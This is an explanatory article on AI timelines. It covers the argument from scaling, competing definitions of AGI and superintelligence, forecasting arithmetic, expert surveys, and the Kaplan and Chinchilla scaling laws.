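# Timelines from narrow AI to AGI and superintelligence: the argument from scaling and the objections to it

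## The argument from scaling and the terms it uses

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, best given as probabilities over years. Much of the case for short timelines rests on an argument from scaling. The resources put into AI systems and the systems' test scores have risen steadily for years. If these trends continue for a few more years, the argument goes, they will lead to systems that match people at most intellectual work and, soon afterwards, to systems that far exceed them. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of such a future, that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years.

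The argument begins from narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. A standard example is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that Deep Blue's special-purpose chips gave it some 3,000 times more computing power for chess than for anything else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every cognitive field. These are working definitions. Others exist, and a forecaster's date for AGI depends on which one they use.

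### How a language model is made and used

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each is built around a neural network, a very long series of additions and multiplications whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

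The parameters start out random, and Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes the cycle that makes them useful. The network receives a stretch of real text and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. A formula uses those probabilities to score how badly the network predicted the text. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the real text more likely. In this stage, called pretraining, developers repeat the cycle over an enormous body of writing and computer code, the training data. Nobody programs grammar, chemistry or arithmetic into the model. It learns whatever it does of these subjects because they help predict the next token.

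The number that measures bad prediction is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The loss on a whole text is the average over its *T* tokens:

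loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(token | all the tokens before it)

Developers usually report it on held-out text, which they exclude from the training data so that a model cannot score well by memorising the answers.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki calls this quantity log-perplexity. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, as *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) points out. These losses mean that the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. The increases look small compared with the difference in what the models can do. This is a standing difficulty with loss,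 which is exact but is not measured in units of ability.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is not the same as answering a question or finishing a job, so developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning. In the version most relevant here, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests, and training makes the kinds of output that passed more likely. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants at this stage, and pretraining loss does not measure any of that learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, and infers that OpenAI's progress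 between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training.

Running the finished model is called inference. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a hard question can use far more computation than an easy one. Developers also connect the model to software called a harness, which lets it run programs, search for information and work through a task over many steps. The model and harness together are called an agent.

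Compute is the amount of calculation used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, that comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the same figure and put GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵. Better methods reach the same performance with less compute, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a developer quadruples its physical compute in a year and better methods make each operation three times as effective, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

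### The four premises

With these terms the argument can be stated in four steps.

1. Capability rises predictably with effective compute.
2. Effective compute will keep growing fast for years.
3. The capability reached in that time is enough for AGI.
4. AGI will speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows soon.

Premises 1 to 3 give a date for AGI, and premise 4 extends the forecast to superintelligence. Each premise relies on the ones before it, so doubts compound. A reader who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41 per cent. AGI could still arrive soon by a route the argument leaves out, such as a new method that needs little compute, so the remaining 59 per cent is not the chance that AGI is far away.

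People who reject the argument do so at different points. One dispute is over what exactly can be predicted. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied to OpenAI's figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Both can be right, because loss can follow a smooth curve while the abilities of a model at a given point on it still come as a surprise. Premise 3 requires a claim about those abilities.

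*larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay from the years after GPT-3, had already discussed that gap between loss and ability. It sets out the enthusiasts' case as a series of claims, the first being that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss. It then forecasts that larger models will still not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, remain weak at the reasoning itself, and perhaps become components of some future AGI. The mathematical results that Pachocki reports show that the forecast about reasoning was wrong. They do not refute the essay's doubt that lower loss alone would be enough, because they came after developers had added reinforcement learning and long reasoning at inference.

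On premise 4, the developers say that AI's contribution to AI research has already begun to matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as "exponentially more powerful" and as automating more of the work of building their successors. Outsiders can check only part of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the matter using internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative.

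### Doubling times and dates

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Training compute rose about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which were announced 34 months apart. That is about six doublings, with a doubling time of between five and six months. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply, so forecasters use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, commonly ten (an "order of magnitude"). Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a line that bends upwards means that the growth rate is rising.

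In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Kurzweil (2001) blames poor forecasts on extending the recent pace of change in a straight line. He illustrates the mistake with an old story in which an emperor agrees to pay for the game of chess with one grain of rice for the first square, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. After 32 squares he owes about four billion grains, the yield of one large field, and after all 64 he owes about 18 million trillion.

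For dates, the useful fact is how little the starting level matters. If a quantity doubles every *D* years, the time it needs to reach a target is

years = *D* × log₂(target ÷ starting level)

The forecast wait is proportional to the doubling time but depends only logarithmically on the starting level. Suppose some measure has to grow a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. The table gives the wait in years for three doubling times, and for the case where the forecaster has overestimated today's level.

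| Today's true level | Doubling every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Half the estimate | 2.7 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| A tenth of the estimate | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |

With a six-month doubling time, a tenfold mistake about the present shifts the forecast by 20 months. A twofold mistake about the doubling time makes the forecast five years too early if the true doubling time is longer, or two and a half years too late if it is shorter. This asymmetry is one reason a forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than their median, the year by which the chance reaches one half. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to their scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

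The forecast date for AGI depends on the logarithm of the compute it needs, which reduces the effect of errors in that estimate but doesn't eliminate it. If compute doubles every six months, an error of a factor of a million moves the date by about twenty doublings, or ten years.

Small changes in the assumed growth rate can produce very large figures. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026), starts with an AI that can complete tasks that take a skilled person 87 hours and supposes that this length doubles every month. After seven months, it would reach 11,136 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Halving the starting figure would delay that result by one month, but with a doubling time of seven months, the length would reach only 174 hours in the same period. The post warns against expecting the doubling time to stay constant.

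Rates of progress do change. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and traced it to models trained to reason. OpenAI's loss figures bend more sharply. Cotra and colleagues fit them with two straight lines, one falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and the other by about 0.156 a year since. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the older rate and about one year at the newer rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports the objection, doubts it but concedes that the held-out sample is small. Either way, a forecaster who extended the 2022–2025 line would have missed the later figures.

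These calculations need a quantity that can meaningfully double. Compute is such a quantity because it is a count of operations, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that capability is not. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature, and no such scale exists for AI. The objection does not apply to forecasts about compute. But a straight line on a capability chart depends partly on the measure its makers chose, and without a further argument, extending the line predicts only future scores on that measure.

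### Where the argument came from

The oldest part of the argument is premise 4. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought such a machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but had no trend from which to derive the date. Moravec used the trend in computer hardware. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion about a million times over, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 trillion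 instructions per second. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every year by the late 1990s, and Moravec concluded that machines costing around $1,000 would reach the brain's level in the 2020s. At that pace, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would have moved the date by little more than three years. On the separate question of whether anyone would know how to program such a machine, Moravec answered that AI had so far improved about as fast as its researchers got better hardware. Kurzweil extended the trend back through 49 calculators and computers to the start of the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years in the period before 1950 to one year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to take over, as had happened four times before.

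*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, combined brain estimates and hardware trends into a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject a much wider audience. A New Yorker profile, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, credits the book less with new ideas than with imposing the rigour of analytic philosophy on a messy body of existing ones. GPT-3 then provided the evidence from working systems that the argument had lacked. It was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and used an old and simple design, yet the diminishing returns that many researchers expected did not appear, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, generalised from this result: intelligence may be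 little more than simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a scale nobody had yet been able to afford. This put premise 1 at the centre of the argument. Forecasters could now train a series of models, plot the results and extend the line, instead of guessing how much computing a brain does and hoping that software would follow. Gwern judged that Moravec's old dates were holding up, but left open whether the curve would flatten into an S-shape or lead to a singularity.

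## What is meant by narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

A forecaster who predicts when AI will match skilled people across most cognitive work has to decide which people set the standard, which work counts and how much of it is "most". Two forecasters who agree about every trend can still give dates years apart because they made these choices differently.

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace a person in almost any operation that needs intelligence. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and one of the paper's authors, independently coined the term in 2001.

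Gubrud's wording mixed two standards, resembling a brain and doing what people do. Most later definitions keep only the second. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues defend this choice in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They argue that an AGI need not think like a person or have experiences, because the neural networks behind today's language models succeeded without learning as people do, and scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine. They also judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use, so that a law against AI doctors, for example, would not delay the arrival of AGI.

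### Levels of performance and generality

A narrow system can perform extremely well, so Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate performance and generality separately. They call a system general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They define five levels of performance above "no AI", each with a narrow and a general version.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
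|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (artificial superintelligence) |

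The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for written English is fluent, literate adults. To get a general rating, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, but it may do much better or worse on the rest. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

These ratings date from September 2023, and models have improved greatly since. It is hard to settle whether a current model has reached "Competent AGI", because the framework has no agreed list of tasks and no numerical threshold for "most". The split between narrow and general is also coarse. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces it with a series of levels, one of which is success across the majority of human cognitive domains.

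### Scores based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It takes its tasks from intelligence testing, adapting the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on how people's test results vary together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities. The paper turns these into ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

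| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The trend in the total score can't be used to predict when models will be able to store long-term memories, because both models scored zero on that ability and none of the 30 points gained came from it. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart. At the same pace, gaining the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029, but those points include the ones for long-term memory.

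Two papers criticise how the total is calculated. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn nine points for processing speed while being unable to retain anything new, and doubts that it should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) traces the problem to the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a system scoring 90 could still have a crippling form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. The objection undermines the use of 57 as a measure of how far there is to go, but it doesn't affect their threshold for AGI, since a total of 100 requires full marks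 in every domain under any weighting.

In Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels framework, Burnell and colleagues do not combine results into an overall score. They list ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. They propose giving the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the system's percentile on each faculty. They treat a score above the median on all ten as a sign that a system would do well in many real situations. Most people would fail this standard. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten, though the true share is higher because the faculties tend to rise and fall together. When the paper appeared in March 2026, there were no suitable tests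 for several of the faculties, including learning.

The two approaches also differ over tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in software, although they admit this is a little like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious, and describe long prompts and external search as "capability contortions" that make up for poor memory and give a false impression of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition based on human test scores does not specify whether a system must act on its own initiative or may wait for a prompt.

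### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter includes initiative in its definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because it concerns what most people want to know about AI. But it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities connected with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They interpret OpenAI's standard as closer to their "Exceptional" level than to the lower "Competent" level.

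The ambiguity had commercial consequences. The blogger natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, reports that OpenAI's board could once end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. The companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. Hendrycks and colleagues cite press reports that the two firms had considered using $100 billion in profit as the test for AGI, and object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

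The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most carefully specified work-based test of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The test is met when more than half of the survey panel agrees that AGI exists.

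The Institute fixes the human standard at 2025 performance so that workers who improve by using AI do not keep raising the standard. Because the test covers "every" occupation, an AI that falls short in one fails. The requirement of commercial availability excludes any system that a developer keeps for its own use, however capable it is. The panel vote is the least objective part of the test, but someone has to judge whether an AI outperforms a lawyer, for example.

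### Automated researchers and superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses milestones that track the automation of AI research. The earliest is the automated coder, roughly an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading developer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Beyond that is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

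AI that automates AI research could arrive before AGI, although premise 4 of the argument from scaling has AGI arriving first and then speeding up research. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as a system that can carry out the whole process of developing better AI without human input, and list it among the kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. A system that is excellent at AI research but poor at teaching, law or interpreting a film might still start the feedback loop.

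Most writers take their definition of superintelligence from Bostrom. As Hendrycks and colleagues give it, this definition requires AI to outperform people by a wide margin in nearly every intellectual field that matters. Morris and colleagues require artificial superintelligence to outperform every person on most tasks, but the margin can be small. The implications of a forecast therefore depend on which definition it uses. A system slightly better than the best chemist, lawyer and programmer would transform those professions, but the idea of an intelligence explosion usually involves a far more capable system. Neither definition requires the system to replace human labour. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost everything, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

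### Three hard cases

The definitions give different results when a system is strong in one respect and weak in another. The table shows whether three hypothetical systems would reach the milestone. The first proves famous theorems but loses money running a café. The second matches experts in every field but at a hundred times their cost. The third can do every separate task in an office but cannot do any whole job.

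| Milestone | Theorems but no café | Experts' work at 100 times the cost | Every task, no whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Possibly, since "most" tasks allows some failures | Yes | Yes, unless the tasks include whole jobs |
| AGI score of 100 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, if weak memory or planning caused the losses | Yes, if it is also fast | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | No, if it fails at most other work too | Unclear | No |
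| Forecasting Research Institute's test | No, if it also fails at office management | No | Yes, if the panel judges tasks one by one |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Depends only on its AI research | Probably not, since the company pays the bill | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | No | No, since it must beat the top experts | Unclear |

A spectacular result in mathematics does not prove that AGI has arrived under any of the definitions, nor does the failure of an AI-run café prove that it is far away.

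The expensive system matters less for long-range forecasts than for short ones. To pass the Institute's test, its cost would have to fall from 100 times that of human labour to five times, a factor of 20. That would take 4.3 years if the cost halved every year, or about 16 months if it fell tenfold every year. If costs keep falling, two forecasters who disagree only about whether cost counts should therefore give dates at most a few years apart.

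The third system shows why lists of tasks can mislead. A job includes deciding what to do next, carrying information from one task to another and noticing when something has gone wrong. If the system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and nothing catches its errors, it will complete a project of 20 linked steps only 36 per cent of the time. The Institute's definition is based on tasks, so this system could satisfy its wording unless the panel regards coordination as a separate task. Lifland and colleagues describe top-expert-dominating AI both as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as able to automate all white-collar work. A system like this would fit the first description but not the second.

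### The effect of wording on expert forecasts

AI researchers make very different predictions when asked about tasks than when asked about jobs. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". The answers predate most of the models trained to reason.

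Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for the previous edition, in 2023. They asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). The abstract of the journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives the combined forecasts.

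| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent chance by (2023 survey) | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 per cent chance by (2023 survey) | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50 per cent chance by (2022 survey) | 2060 | 2164 |

The two 50 per cent dates in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. On the face of it they should be close together, because an occupation is made of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, including the task of coordinating the others, little would prevent them from doing the occupation. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because the question was when occupations could be automated, not when they would be. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the researchers as a group do not seem to have had one settled view that both questions measured. Perhaps people think of a task as something short and well defined, but picture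 a colleague when asked about an occupation.

Reports that quote only the 2047 date therefore omit half the finding. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts, argues for combining the two sets of answers into one forecast. Its author expects this to change the headline forecast considerably, but is only moderately confident that it is an improvement. Combining the answers keeps the result from depending on which question is chosen, though it doesn't show what the respondents had in mind.

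Different definitions cannot explain every disagreement about when AGI will arrive. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI, as the Institute defines it, in 2050 if it arrives this century. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. They expect their milestone much sooner even though it requires more skill than the Institute's, although it has no price limit. The gap must come mostly from different beliefs about AI.

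### Whether the milestones mislead

Some researchers think a more precise definition of AGI would not solve the problem, because AI ability is "jagged". It is far above human level in some respects and far below it in others, so there may be no moment at which AI as a whole reaches human level. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, gave this reason for doubting that AGI would be the next big breakthrough. Bengio had co-authored Hendrycks and colleagues' definition four months earlier. The practical worry was that a system could already be dangerous in one respect while still weak in others, and that people waiting for AGI would overlook the danger.

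A date for AGI is still meaningful when AI reaches human level at different tasks in different years, but it depends on the share of tasks the definition requires. A definition that requires "most" tasks is met around the middle of those years, one that requires 90 per cent is met late, and one that requires "every" task is met in the last year. If those years are spread over 20 years, forecasts of AGI can be many years apart even when the forecasters agree about the facts. Under the strictest definitions, AI would also exceed people at nearly every other task by the time it matched them at the last one, so AGI and something close to superintelligence could arrive together.

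Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has argued that human intelligence is specialised, so "general" is the wrong word for a system that matches it. People are good at what evolution and upbringing prepared them for and bad at much else. This is a fair objection to the name but a weaker one to the definitions above, which require a system to be as broad as a person and don't assume that people can do everything.

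The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. Bender says it has served as a marketing term since 1956 and now covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching and text generators, which are separate systems built for particular purposes. Bender argues that giving them one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. Bender is right that progress in one of these fields is weak evidence about another, and a forecaster who cites AlphaFold as a step towards AGI needs to explain why it is one. The point is less convincing for current language models, in which one set of parameters can translate, write software and prove theorems. Bender also warns that discussions of AI without working definitions risk incoherence, and the survey results support this warning.

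In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that a system might satisfy some definition of AGI but deny that much would follow. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed world politics at once. They argue that neither would be true of AGI. Its economic effects would depend on companies developing products, retraining staff and reorganising their work, and on governments changing laws, a process that took decades with electricity and computing. As AI made some work cheap, people would also move to work it could not yet do, so the meaning of "most economically valuable work" would keep changing. They call this general outlook "AI as normal technology".

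They find a flaw in each common way of defining AGI. Definitions based on impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world more than the system. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. Definitions based on humanlike inner workings are very hard to test. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that do well on them but may be of little use elsewhere. They draw a similar distinction when discussing catastrophic risk, between capability (what a system can do) and power (what people allow it to affect). They argue that people can keep withholding power however capable the systems become.

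The argument about adoption is strong for hospitals, courts and factories but weaker for AI research, where the developer of a new system is also its first user and needs nobody's permission to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as computing costs and slow data collection from the real world, but they admit they could be wrong about self-improvement and call for early warning systems. In a 2026 conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan maintained that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, and defended the normal-technology view as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs.

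Forecasters can avoid much of this dispute by naming a concrete threshold instead of using the word AGI. Automated AI research is the obvious candidate, because Premise 4 depends on it directly, it involves only one industry, and developers can track it from their own records. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) collects some of the figures. Anthropic reported that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

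How far Anthropic had automated its work by the summer of 2026 depends on the measure. It had largely done so when measured by the share of code, but was about a quarter of the way there when measured by the share of research done with little supervision. The superhuman AI researcher is another standard, based on whether a company would rather give up its AI systems or its human researchers, and no company has had to make that choice.

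## Whether more computation reliably makes models more capable

Premise 1 of the argument from scaling, that capability rises predictably with effective compute, combines the claim that more compute lowers a model's loss with the claim that a model with lower loss can do more. Researchers have measured the first relationship carefully since 2020, but the second is harder even to state exactly. Since 2024, developers have also put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of either, so those effects need separate evidence.

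### From compute to loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. They found that loss followed a power law. Each time the model grew by a given factor, its loss shrank by a given factor, provided that it had enough data and training. For a model with *N* parameters the law was

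*L*(*N*) = (*N*c ÷ *N*)^0.076

where *N*c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The exponent for data was 0.095. For compute, spent in the best way, it was 0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, about a millionfold increase.

The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the design of the network hardly affected them. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends flattening at the top of their range, but noted that they would have to flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly.

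They also advised that, with ten times the compute, developers should make a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Although their exponents suggest that adding data is more effective than adding parameters, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so most of the extra compute should go to model size. Developers largely followed the advice. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher trained on about as much text as the smaller GPT-3.

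Kaplan and colleagues' advice to increase model size faster than training data turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers reduce this rate during a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model. The loss measured partway through a long run is worse than the loss from a run planned to stop at that point, so their method underestimated how well models do when trained on less data.

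Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that has since become the standard scaling law, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test it:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. The researchers estimate the constants *A*, *B*, α and β from their training runs. Training compute *C* is about 6*ND*, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on less text, and the best split between model size and data balances the two added losses.

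At the best split, the reducible loss (everything above *E*) falls with compute as

*L* − *E* ∝ *C*^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the original constants, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, the exponent is 0.155. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30 per cent of the reducible loss (10^−0.155 ≈ 0.70). Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.155)).

The formula's constants later needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the original paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. One reason to doubt the original constants was that their published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the constants were wrong because the fitting program had averaged its errors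 instead of adding them up, and had stopped too early.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best ratio of tokens to parameters, at Chinchilla's scale | About 70 | About 20 |
| Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

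The correction matters more to engineers than to forecasters. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 88 in about 3.2 years and by a factor of 49 in about 2.8, a difference of about five months. The corrected ratio of 20 tokens per parameter agrees with the other two methods in the original paper and with the way DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

Training Chinchilla tested the scaling law, since it used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The next table applies the corrected constants to both models, to GPT-3, and to a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute.

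| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 230 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.054 | 0.050 | 1.92 |

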